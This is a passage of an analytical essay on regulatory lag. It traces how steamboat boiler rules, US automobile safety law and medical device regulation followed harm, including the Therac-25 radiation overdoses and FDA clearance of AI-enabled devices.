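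On the western rivers the rate fell earlier than that. Most of the tenfold fall came before anyone had a full theory of boilers, and so did the sharp drop of 1853. A hydrostatic test can find a weak boiler even if nobody knows why it is weak. By 1836 the Franklin Institute had disproved the main false theories, but ignorance was common on the boats, as Leveson says. The printers made only 500 separate copies of the Institute's report. Engineers sometimes trained for as little as three months, and many saw no need for books. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) quotes a captain who watched the *Knoxville* blow up at New Orleans in December 1850. Its engineer had refused to buy a pamphlet on explosions that same day, saying he understood his business.

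Langlois and colleagues credit the earlier fall to several gradual changes. By the end of the 1830s, builders had settled on one basic engine design and could improve it in small steps. They replaced cast-iron boiler heads with wrought iron and fitted glass gauges that showed the water level. Langlois and colleagues think the most important change may have been the "doctor pump", which had its own engine and kept water flowing to the boiler when the boat stopped. Earlier pumps ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did, while the fire kept burning. The water level then fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened, which is why most explosions happened at or near a dock.

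The timing is a problem for this explanation. Doctor pumps, glass gauges and wrought-iron heads all became common around 1850, too late to explain the fall in the 1820s and 1830s, but early enough to account for part of the drop that the regression attributes to the law. Langlois and colleagues also suggest that boats with fewer owners were better supervised. But the share of boats with five or more owners rose from 24 per cent in 1830 to 32 per cent in 1840, before falling to 14 per cent by 1860.

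They suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules, but their equation has no variable for research, and their own historical account gives reasons to doubt the claim. The Institute's findings reached a wide public only in 1849, when the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from them. One device that came out of the research, the Evans safety guard, used an alloy that melted at a set temperature to warn of an overheated boiler. The Treasury had it fitted to hundreds of boats by 1855, but it apparently did not work well, and by the early 1860s resistance from engineers had ended its use.

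Opponents of regulation can cite the paper for the tenfold fall before any effective law, and supporters can cite it for the 65 per cent cut afterwards. The evidence for the cut is better because it rests on a sudden change in years when many boats were running, while the size of the earlier fall depends heavily on the first few years of data. Only two boats exploded in each of 1831 and 1832, so one more in either year would have raised that year's rate by half. The earlier fall was also uneven, and the rate nearly tripled between 1832 and 1838. The figure for 1830, the worst year, is probably too high because the table repeats the person-miles of 1828, although the fleet's tonnage had grown by 29 per cent.

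The paper is also a first draft, and Mashaw still described it as unpublished in 2008. Two of its tables give slightly different explosion rates for 1854 and 1856. It reports a result of 5.31 for a test of whether the whole pattern changed after the law, but the sums beside that result give about 3.9. This is still above the threshold of 2.71, so the error doesn't change the conclusion.

### The five dates

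| | Steamboat boilers in the United States |
|---|---|
| First serious harm | 1816, the *Washington* |
| First systematic reliability method | 1831–36, the Franklin Institute's experiments |
| First shared standard | 1852, in the federal law itself |
| First binding rule | 1826 in Alabama; 1838 for the whole country |
| First measured effect | 1853, in figures that the inspectors published by 1857 |

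The first federal rule came 22 years after the first deaths, and the first with effective enforcement came 36 years after. France had regulated steam boilers since 1823, and Mashaw judges its rules more sophisticated than the American law of 1852. The Franklin Institute had printed the French rules in English by 1832, so Congress could have copied them 20 years before it passed the 1852 law.

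## Automobile deaths and the federal safety law of 1966

Unlike steamboat explosions, road deaths did not fall sharply as soon as a strong federal law took effect. The federal count of American road deaths begins in 1899 and estimates of miles driven begin in 1921, so both are available for more than 40 years before the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 and nearly 60 years after it.

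| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 104 | 18,400 | 17.6 |
| 1961 | 737 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 925 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1975 | 1,327 | 44,525 | 3.35 |
| 1990 | 2,144 | 44,599 | 2.08 |
| 2010 | 2,967 | 32,999 | 1.11 |
| 2025 | 3,324 | 36,640 | 1.10 |

Between 1924 and 1966, deaths per mile driven fell by more than two thirds, but Americans drove nine times as far, so annual deaths nearly tripled. Between 1966 and 2025, the rate fell by four fifths while Americans drove 3.6 times as far, and annual deaths fell by 28 per cent. The 2025 figures come from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that grew out of the 1966 Act.

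The rate fell by an average of 2.7 per cent a year in both periods, but this match depends on the years chosen, so it doesn't show that the Act changed nothing. If the rate had kept falling from its 1966 level at the earlier pace, it would have been 2.83 in 1990 and 1.46 in 2014. The actual rates were 2.08 and 1.08, about a quarter lower. The projected and actual rates met again only because the actual rate stopped improving after 2010. A projection from 1961 makes the Act look less effective. The rate fell by 3.4 per cent a year between 1924 and 1961, and at that pace it would have reached 0.55 by 2025, half the actual figure. Nobody knows which of these paths, if either, the rate would have followed without the Act.

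The two projections differ because of an upturn in the early 1960s. From 1961 to 1966 the rate rose by 12 per cent and travel by 26 per cent, so deaths rose by 40 per cent. A statistician at the National Safety Council, a private body that compiled the accident figures, thought in 1962 that travel was growing faster than the roads and traffic-control programmes. Another cause was that the large generation born after the Second World War was beginning to drive.

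The upturn mattered politically because the industry and its allies had long cited the falling death rate per mile as proof of progress. The campaigner Ralph Nader called this progress an illusion. Deaths per 100,000 people had barely changed, from 26.1 in 1940 to 24.9 in 1964. Each mile of driving had become safer, but a person was about as likely to die on the road in any given year. The council replied, correctly, that deaths per mile measure the danger of exposure to traffic.

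### Standards and state laws before 1966

In 1924, Secretary of Commerce Herbert Hoover held a national conference on road safety. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024), a history of the government's role in road safety, the conference's report on motor vehicles made 26 recommendations about safe design. None was binding, and for the next four decades officials and safety groups focused mainly on drivers and roads.

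Manufacturers wrote their own standards through the Society of Automotive Engineers, which had published them since about 1910, at first mainly to make parts interchangeable. When Congress considered rules for cars, the manufacturers' trade association testified that nationally recognised performance standards already existed. Some of these standards made cars safer. Manufacturers began to offer factory-fitted lap belts as an option in 1956, according to *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (Kahane, 2015), a statistical review for NHTSA. Stronger door locks came in the 1960s under industry standards that the government later adopted, and Kahane credits them with saving 1,127 lives in 2012.

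States had licensed drivers and set speed limits since the early 1900s, but few laws covered the design of cars. In 1961 Wisconsin became the first state to require seat belts in new cars, and others followed. Howard Pyle, who ran the National Safety Council, told the Senate that such state laws were the main reason the industry had adopted belts. But a House committee complained in 1966 that safety groups had spent 40 years trying to persuade state legislatures to pass even minimum uniform laws, with a "lamentable lack of success".

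Engineers already knew a good deal about making cars safer. Researchers at Cornell collected data on crash injuries in the 1950s. The insurer Liberty Mutual spent $250,000 over ten years on a project with the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory that produced prototype safety cars in 1957 and 1961. The second had 24 safety features, including a rollover bar and a steering assembly less likely to injure the driver.

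Accounts differ on whether buyers would have paid for such features. In 1956 Ford advertised a car on its safety equipment. Weingroff (2021), in *A Moment in Time*, writes that the model did not sell and that the industry then dropped safety from its advertising. Nader answered that Ford had also finished behind Chevrolet in other years, and that Ford's own figures showed strong sales of the safety options. If Nader was right, the industry was wrong to conclude from Ford's 1956 sales that buyers did not want safety features.

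The government's first national requirements applied only to cars it bought. Representative Kenneth Roberts of Alabama got a bill to set them through the House in 1959 and again in 1962, but the Senate did not pass it until 1964. President Lyndon Johnson signed it that August. In June 1965 the General Services Administration, which buys the government's vehicles, published 17 standards for the 1967 models it would buy. They covered belt anchorages, padded dashboards, dual brakes and steering wheels that absorb impact.

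Nader thought the agency had given in to the industry. The agency had let company engineers comment on the final draft, and most of the standards endorsed equipment that manufacturers already sold as options. Pyle believed the standards were improving cars for everyone. Senator Abraham Ribicoff disagreed, and doubted that the industry would have accepted some of the items if senators had not called it to testify.

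### Nader, General Motors and the Act

In April 1959 Nader, a year out of law school, published an article arguing that Detroit designed cars for style, cost and performance but not safety. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a senator, published a similar argument that month. Ribicoff opened hearings on the government's role in road safety on 22 March 1965, eight months before Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared.

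Nader's main argument was that drivers would always make mistakes, and that a well-designed car could protect them and everyone else when they did. Safety campaigns had instead blamed "the nut behind the wheel" and tried to improve the driver. Nader argued that safety measures are more reliable when they don't depend on people's repeated cooperation. The book's first chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, made by General Motors (GM), which Nader said was prone to lose its grip at the rear and roll over.

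Johnson sent Congress a bill on 2 March 1966. Within days the press reported that GM had hired private detectives to investigate Nader. The detectives had asked his acquaintances about his private life and whether he was anti-Semitic, and Nader suspected that women who approached him were part of a blackmail attempt. GM's president, James Roche, apologised at a televised hearing on 22 March but denied that the investigators had used women as bait. Ribicoff told Nader that the detectives had received $6,700 and found nothing. GM later settled Nader's lawsuit for $425,000, and Nader promised to spend what remained after expenses on monitoring GM.

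The scandal probably did more to strengthen the law than to bring it about, since hearings and a bill already existed. When Ribicoff's chief counsel learned that men had followed Nader into a Senate building, he told Ribicoff that a strong bill was as good as passed. The industry first opposed any bill, then proposed discretionary federal powers with a large role for a commission of the states. After the scandal, it asked the House for mandatory standards. The Senate passed its version by 76 votes to 0 and the House by 317 to 0. *Automotive News* reported that when the two versions differed, the negotiators chose the strongest sections of each. Johnson signed the Act on 9 September 1966.

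The 1966 law required the government to issue the first safety standards for new cars by the end of January 1967. The standards took effect on 1 January 1968. Manufacturers also had to notify owners of safety defects, and they faced fines of up to $1,000 for each violation, capped at $400,000 for a related series of violations.

More than 1.6 million Americans had died on the roads before the 1966 Act, which makes it one of the clearest cases of regulatory lag. Ordinary crashes, rather than a single disaster, had killed tens of thousands of people every year since the 1920s. Congress acted after the death rate had begun to rise, a book had blamed carmakers for unsafe cars, and the largest carmaker had embarrassed itself.

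### Whether the standards saved lives

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the new standards had saved no lives on balance. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the devices included seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that collapse in a crash, windscreens that resist penetration, dual brakes and padded dashboards. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without them. Peltzman objected that these studies assumed the devices did not change how people drove. A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to avoid one, and may drive faster or less carefully.

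If the devices cut deaths per crash by a sixth, drivers would have to crash 20 per cent more often to cancel the gain. Pedestrians would then be worse off, because they would face more crashes and get none of the protection.

To test this, Peltzman related deaths from 1947 to 1965 to factors such as income, speed, alcohol and the number of young drivers, then used the pattern to project what deaths after 1965 would have been without regulation. Actual deaths were no lower than the projection. Peltzman was most confident that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate", a line quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). The yearly data suggested that the devices had saved some occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), a version written for a policy institute, Peltzman called the evidence "broadly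 consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

The conclusion was influential. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, wrote that many researchers thought the standards had failed to save lives. But Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, had already disputed it, pointing to several studies that had found large reductions in occupant deaths from belts and the new designs. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found that the legislation had been important in reducing deaths, with little or no sign of offsetting behaviour.

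Peltzman also studied the standards while their effect was still small. They applied only to new cars, most cars on the road were older, and few people wore belts. By Kahane's estimates, safety technologies prevented only about 5 per cent of the occupant deaths that would otherwise have happened in 1972. Total road deaths rose by 4 per cent that year, so a projection from yearly totals could easily miss a saving of 5 per cent.

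Kahane worked from individual crashes instead of national trends. Since 1975 NHTSA has produced 82 evaluations of safety technologies, most of them comparing cars built just before a technology arrived with cars built just after. Kahane combined the results. Take 1,000 drivers who die in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 equipment and no belts:

- A collapsing steering column cuts deaths by 12.1 per cent, to 879.
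- A lap-and-shoulder belt, if worn, cuts the remainder by 42 per cent, to 510.
- An airbag cuts the remainder by 25.3 per cent, to 381.

Kahane ran this calculation backwards, inferring that if 381 belted drivers died in modern cars with airbags, 1,000 would have died in 1960 cars. He applied the method to federal crash records and estimated that 613,501 lives were saved from 1960 to 2012, including 329,715 by seat belts and 42,856 by frontal airbags.

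Over the same years the death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 per cent. Kahane attributes a 56 per cent reduction to vehicle technology and a 57 per cent reduction to everything else, including safer roads, less drunk driving, better emergency medicine and an older population. The two reductions multiply, leaving 0.44 × 0.43, or about 19 per cent, of the starting rate.

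The timing also helps to explain why the overall trend shows no break in 1966. In 1975 the average car was still less than 10 per cent safer than in 1955. Most of the improvement in the first decade came from other causes, as the post-war generation grew out of its most dangerous driving years, new interstate highways opened, and the oil crisis brought a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour. The biggest gain from vehicle technology came between 1984 and 1988, when yearly lives saved rose from 4,835 to 11,292 as states began to require people to wear the belts that had been in their cars for years. Seat belts were the most valuable safety device, but they worked only if people fastened them, and Nader had wanted protection that needed no cooperation from drivers.

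Kahane's total includes lives saved by equipment that manufacturers fitted before a standard required it, and by some that no standard ever required, so it is not an estimate of what the Act achieved. It also can't be used to test Peltzman's argument, because the method infers lives saved from the deaths that occurred. If safer cars had led people to crash more often, the extra crashes would have raised the estimate. Kahane acknowledges assuming that driving would have been the same without the technologies. Still, for extra crashes to have cancelled the whole benefit by 2012, safer cars would have had to more than double the number of potentially fatal crashes, which is hard to believe given the overall fall in deaths.

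The largest figure in circulation is much weaker. The Center for Auto Safety, which Nader helped to found, calculated that 3.5 million people had been saved in 50 years (*On 50th Anniversary of Ralph Nader's 'Unsafe at Any Speed'*, The Nation, 2015). The center assumed that the death rate would have stayed at 5.50 without the 1966 laws, though it had fallen by more than two thirds in the previous four decades. The center's director credited safer roads and traffic laws as well as safer cars.

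### From forcing technology to recalls

Congress expected the new agency to make manufacturers build cars they would not otherwise have built. By 1976 it had issued about 50 standards, but it then retreated, as Mashaw and Harfst describe in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017). They argue that courts reduced the regulators' power over manufacturers, whereas Mashaw's work on steamboats showed inspectors gaining power over owners.

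Mashaw and Harfst see the turning point as a 1972 case that the agency lost to Chrysler over a rule on passive restraints, such as airbags, which protect people without their having to do anything. The court accepted most of the rule but sent it back because the agency had not specified the crash-test dummies precisely enough. The agency lost two other cases that year. Courts were much more willing to uphold recalls, where the agency had to show a defect but not that fixing it was worth the cost. By the mid-1980s, they write, the agency had largely stopped making rules and was recalling defective cars instead. They call the years from about 1986 to 2002 the "Ice Age of Rulemaking".

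Airbags show how the retreat delayed safety improvements. The government first proposed a passive-restraint rule in 1969. After the 1972 ruling it delayed and revised the requirement several times, and in 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled it. The Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in 1983, a new rule phased in automatic belts or airbags from the 1987 models, and in 1991 Congress ordered airbags for both front seats. All new cars had to have them by the 1998 model year, 29 years after the first proposal. Mashaw and Harfst think that deferring to the industry's timetable may have led to more deaths, though early airbags also killed some children and small adults, so a faster rule would have needed better designs.

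When the agency returned to rulemaking in this century, it mostly required technology that manufacturers were already fitting. For example, manufacturers had developed and begun to sell electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, before the agency made it compulsory. Such a rule extends the technology to the last buyers and the cheapest cars, but some or all of them would have got it anyway.

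Coglianese told a Senate subcommittee that the retreat was largely a myth (*Testimony of Cary Coglianese*, 2013). The agency's safety rules filled 218 pages of the federal code in 1976 and 572 in 2002. The standards added an average of $268 to the cost of a car in 1968–78 and $760 in 1991–2001, in constant prices. Manufacturers started many of the recalls that Mashaw and Harfst counted. Coglianese suggested that any slowdown could be due to tighter budgets, fading public support or the normal life cycle of a new agency, which deals with the obvious problems first.

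These figures show that the agency kept writing rules, but not whether the rules were ahead of the industry. The cost per car is also cumulative, since a car built in 1995 still carried the equipment required in 1970. Both accounts can be right about the years after 2000, when the agency issued many costly rules that manufacturers had little reason to fight. The shift matters for regulatory lag because a recall can begin only after a defective car has been sold, often after it has hurt someone.

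### Automated driving

Some regulators moved early on self-driving cars. In 2011 Nevada passed a law allowing them on its roads. California's 2014 testing rules required companies to report collisions within ten days and to count how often a human had to take over. The first American death linked to automated steering came in May 2016, when a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, hit a lorry's trailer in Florida. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. By the rule of three, the small test fleets of 2014 could not have shown whether they were safer than human drivers, so California had good reason to ask for reports before setting a numerical standard.

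In June 2021, after the deaths, NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report serious crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. In June 2025 it relaxed the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report the worst crashes. The order requires disclosure but does not set a level of safety. In 2025 the agency also proposed a voluntary national programme for automated vehicles and announced plans to revise standards that assume a human driver, such as those for windscreen wipers. At the end of that year there was no federal standard for how well an automated car had to drive.

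Mashaw and Harfst noted that the agency preferred to issue policy statements about automated cars, and anticipated that it might enforce them through recalls even though it described them as non-binding. In December 2023, after an investigation into Autopilot crashes, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger checks that drivers were paying attention.

The United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules regulated one type of automated system before it reached the market. In June 2020 the forum adopted a regulation for cars that take over driving within a motorway lane, initially at up to 60 kilometres per hour. The regulation came into force in January 2021, two months before Honda began leasing the first such car in Japan. But it binds only the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. The forum's rule for driver-assistance systems like Autopilot took effect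 in September 2024, eight years after the Florida crash. The forum also set June 2026 as the target for adopting a broader regulation on automated driving.

The early rules covered products that were new or not yet on sale, so they threatened few existing sales. Autopilot was already in many customers' cars when it first killed someone, and it stayed in use for years before either the UN rule or the recall.

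### The five dates

| | Automobiles in the United States |
|---|---|
| First serious harm | 1899, when the federal count begins with 26 deaths |
| First systematic reliability method | 1950s, Cornell's crash-injury data and safety cars |
| First shared standard | From about 1910, by the Society of Automotive Engineers; for safety equipment, by the early 1960s |
| First binding rule | Early 1900s for drivers; 1961 for seat belts, in Wisconsin; 1968 for car design nationally |
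| First measured effect | 1970s, with Peltzman finding no net saving and other researchers a large one |

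## Medical devices and the laws of 1938, 1976 and 1990

No one can track the safety of medical devices with a rate like deaths per mile, because hospitals seldom counted how often they used a device and for decades reported few of its failures. The laws are easier to trace. Congress brought devices under federal control in three stages, in 1938, 1976 and 1990, and harm played a different part in each.

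### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the Act of 1938

The first law to cover medical devices, passed in 1938, was a response to deaths caused by a drug. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial medicine, and its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. No law required a toxicity test. A few animal experiments would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already published studies showing it. Less than six gallons of the mixture killed more than 100 people.

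The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to recover the rest. Its only legal ground for seizing the product was misbranding, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power over it.

The campaign for the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 began well before these deaths. The Senate held hearings between 1933 and 1935, and *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* lists 12 days of House subcommittee hearings in July and August 1935. By Ballentine's account, the parties had settled most of their disagreements by 1937 but the bill had stalled, and the deaths "hastened final enactment". The deaths also led Congress to add a section that required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

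The elixir had little influence on the device provisions. The FDA had wanted power over devices since the start of the campaign for a new law, and its travelling examples of bad products included the Wilhide Exhaler, which promised to cure tuberculosis. Other products in the collection, including an eyelash dye and a radium tonic, had blinded or killed people. Harm therefore came before the campaign, although the most famous case, the elixir, came late in it. The Act let the agency pursue fraudulent and mislabelled devices but did not require approval before sale. Needleman writes in *The Medical Device Amendments of 1976* that Congress intended only limited control, at a time when most devices were simple.

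### A laboratory disc and the Act of 1976

In May 1962 President John F. Kennedy sent Congress one bill on drugs and another on devices and cosmetics. To respond quickly to thalidomide, Congress passed the drug bill and put off devices, promising to take them up the following year. It did not pass a device law until 1976, 14 years later. Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's chief lawyer from 1971 to 1975, recounts this history in the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010).

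Every president from 1962 to 1969 endorsed device legislation, but no bill came close to passing. A 1969 Supreme Court ruling ended the stalemate. The Court held that a disc used in laboratories to find out which antibiotics kill a sample of bacteria was legally a drug, though it never touched a patient. It reasoned that the FDA lacked adequate powers over devices, so "drug" had to be read broadly. After the ruling, either the agency would regulate devices as drugs or Congress would have to write a law for them.

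President Richard Nixon's administration gave the question to a committee under Theodore Cooper, who directed the government's heart and lung research institute. The committee searched the medical literature and estimated that devices had caused 10,000 injuries in ten years, 731 of them fatal, according to *The FDA*, a textbook chapter. Most of the injuries involved artificial heart valves, pacemakers or intrauterine contraceptives (IUDs). The true numbers were probably higher, since doctors don't publish every injury.

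The FDA was poorly prepared for the work. According to FDLI (2019), one professional handled all device questions in 1970, but in an FDA oral history Larry Pilot, who joined in late 1969, recalled three professionals and two secretaries. Over the next few years the agency inventoried about 8,000 devices, appointed panels to classify them and set up a bureau to oversee them, all without clear legal authority. Hutt said the officials meant to get the attention of the House of Representatives and succeeded.

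Work toward the 1976 law began before the Dalkon Shield, the IUD often credited with prompting it, went on national sale. Cooper's committee reported in September 1970, and House members introduced a bill a month later. About two million American women used the Shield, which was linked to severe pelvic infections, before its dangers became widely known. By 28 January 1975, when a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the Shield, the Senate had already passed a device bill that the House had failed to finish. Witnesses, including the head of the FDA, said that many of the deaths and much of the illness had been preventable.

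On the same day the Health Research Group (1975), a consumer organisation that Nader had helped to found, wrote to the FDA that the agency needed no new law. The group argued that an IUD is meant to affect a function of the body, so under the 1969 ruling the FDA could treat it as a drug and demand tests. If that was right, the FDA had left this power unused for six years. The Shield made the bill more urgent, but the bill's structure came from Cooper's committee, which existed because of a lawsuit about a paper disc. President Gerald Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments on 28 May 1976.

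### Three classes and a shortcut

The 1976 law sorts devices by risk. Class I devices, such as bandages, need only general controls like honest labelling and registration. Class II devices must also meet standards or other special requirements. Class III devices, such as heart valves, need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to supply evidence that the device is safe and effective.

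The drafters' hardest problem was what to do with devices already on sale. Earlier laws had set deadlines for reviewing old products, but the deadlines had failed. In 1958 Congress allowed three years for food additives, then had to pass two extensions. When Hutt spoke in 2010, the FDA still had not settled the status of 20 drugs sold before 1962. The drafters therefore let old devices stay on the market until the agency reviewed them. They also let manufacturers sell a new device without full approval if it was "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, because it would have been unfair to demand full approval while near-identical rivals needed none.

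Manufacturers notify the FDA of such devices under section 510(k) of the Act. Hutt said that this began as a reporting duty, so that the agency would know what was on the market and could set priorities. Until 1990, he said, a company simply sent in its report and began selling. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a stricter test, in which a company had to seek full approval if it could not convince the FDA that its device was equivalent to an older one. In both accounts, the device is compared with an older product, not with a target failure rate. A device can qualify through a chain of equivalent products that goes back to one from before 1976 that the FDA never tested.

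### How the Therac-25 overdosed six patients

The Therac-25, a machine for treating tumours with radiation, reached the American market through a 510(k) notification. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built it, and clinics in the United States and Canada installed 11. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects.

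The machine had two modes. For shallow tumours it fired a beam of electrons, which magnets spread over a safe area. For deep tumours it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays, which a filter then weakened and evened out. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The main danger was that the strong beam would fire without the target in place.

AECL's previous machine, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the equipment was out of place. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. One programmer had written the software over several years, partly from code for older machines, and left little documentation. In March 1983 AECL analysed the risks with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. AECL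 excluded programming errors from the analysis on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining the figure.

Two patients in Tyler, Texas, died because of a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which parts of a program happen to finish:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, meaning to type "e" for electrons, and went on to the bottom of the screen. The program recorded that data entry was complete.
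2. The program loaded the X-ray settings for the beam and began to adjust the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom.
4. The part of the program that controlled the turntable read the new letter and moved the electron equipment into place.
5. The part that controlled the beam looked for changes only at the start of the eight seconds, so it kept the X-ray settings.
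6. The screen showed that the beam was ready, and the operator turned it on.

The first Tyler patient, in March 1986, should have received 180 rads. Later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The radiation overwhelmed the sensors, so the console displayed a dose far below the prescription, with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. Operators were used to such messages, which sometimes appeared 40 times a day at one clinic, and they could resume treatment by pressing a single key. The Tyler operator pressed it while the patient was trying to get off the table. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

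The overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 came from a different fault. During set-up the program ran the same routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass, and it skipped its check of the turntable whenever the counter was zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command just as the counter returned to zero, while a mirror used for aiming was still in the beam's path. The patient was prescribed 86 rads and received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000.

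By then AECL had been receiving warnings for a year and a half. After the first overdose, at Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985, the clinic's physicist asked the company whether the beam could come on without being spread. Its engineers said it could not. After the second, at Hamilton, Ontario, in July, AECL blamed a faulty switch, though it could not reproduce the fault, and then said its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. In November, Canadian regulators demanded an independent check on the turntable and an end to single-key restarts after dose errors. AECL cut the permitted restarts from five to three and did not install the check. When Yakima reported a suspicious burn in early 1986, the company replied that an overdose was impossible and that it knew of no similar injuries. It told Tyler the same in March, three weeks before the second patient there received a fatal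 dose.

Fritz Hager, the Tyler clinic's physicist, then found the fault by working with the operator until he could type fast enough to reproduce it. AECL advised clinics to pull the cap off the cursor-up key and tape the switch beneath it. The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986, but clinics went on using it while the agency and the company argued over repairs. The FDA did not ask clinics to stop routine treatment until February 1987, after the second Yakima overdose. An AECL manager said that changes designed after the Tyler accidents would have prevented that overdose, but nobody had installed them.

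### Methods that AECL could have used

The Therac-20 is an unusually clean comparison because it contained the same fault. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students started practising on the machine. The students made more mistakes and edited the screen in odd ways, and some of their edits triggered the race condition. The protective circuits stopped the beam each time, so the error on the older machine was, in Leveson and Turner's words, "just a nuisance".

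AECL therefore chose not to carry over an established method, hardware interlocks. Other methods were available. An independent consultant in Hamilton recommended a separate sensor for the turntable in September 1985, six months before the first fatal overdose. A clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant. The US military already required contractors on dangerous projects to log and follow up hazards. Documentation and separate tests of each part of a program were basic software practice. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine set up a group on computers in radiation therapy in 1979, though its members were still writing standards in 1993.

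More testing of the whole machine would not have been enough. AECL told clinics that the software had been used for 2,700 hours. Even if none of those hours had included a dangerous failure, the rule of three would support only a claim of fewer than about one failure per 900 hours, and the rate in the fault tree was far lower. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients in two years without a serious accident. Leveson's *Medical Devices* lists confusing reliability with safety among the causes, because software can work correctly almost every time and still kill when it fails. An interlock limits the damage even when nobody knows the failure rate.

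This reliability lag differs from those of vacuum tubes and steam boilers, where engineers had to find out why things failed. The makers replaced a protection that worked with one they could not evaluate, partly to avoid paying for both. The practice continued after the accidents, and thirty years later Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still fit hardware backups, software often controls them.

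### What the law lacked, and the Act of 1990

Laws already covered the Therac-25. Canada had passed an act on radiation-emitting devices in 1971, and a US radiation safety law let the FDA declare the machine defective and order repairs. The weakness was that officials lacked information. Manufacturers had to report deaths and serious injuries, but hospitals did not have to, and AECL did not report the Marietta overdose until after the deaths in Tyler. In November 1989 the head of Congress's audit office testified that the FDA learned of fewer than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures that devices caused in hospitals.

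The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 required hospitals and other facilities to report such events to manufacturers and the FDA. Companies that filed a 510(k) notice could no longer sell the device until the agency cleared it. The act also gave the FDA authority over how companies designed devices, since its earlier quality rules had mainly covered manufacturing.

The design-control rule followed in 1996 and took effect in June 1997, 12 years after the first Therac-25 overdose. Manufacturers of most higher-risk devices, and of any device run by software, had to write down what the design had to achieve, review the design at set stages, and check the result against the requirements. They also had to validate software, analyse risks and document every later change. AECL would have failed on nearly all of these points. In 1986 an FDA reviewer complained that AECL lacked software specifications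 and a test plan.

The Therac-25 accidents were not the only cause of the 1990 Act. The audit office's complaint covered every kind of device, and Leveson and Turner say only that the FDA improved its reporting system and software guidelines after the accidents. The accidents help explain what the rules require more than why they were passed, since each rule addresses a failure that the investigation had documented.

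### Devices that use AI

The FDA authorised its first AI-enabled devices in 1995. In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko counted 1,614 on the agency's list in September 2026, 1,230 of them for radiology. The FDA authorised six in 2015 and 335 in 2025. About 96 per cent came through the 510(k) route, and only 21 went through full premarket approval.

Few manufacturers have tested whether these devices improve patients' health. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for every device cleared up to December 2025. Thirty-four were linked to registered prospective trials, and three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. A device that measures a heart chamber accurately may not need such a test, so the other 1,354 are not necessarily unsafe. But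 clearance is weak evidence that a device improves patients' health.

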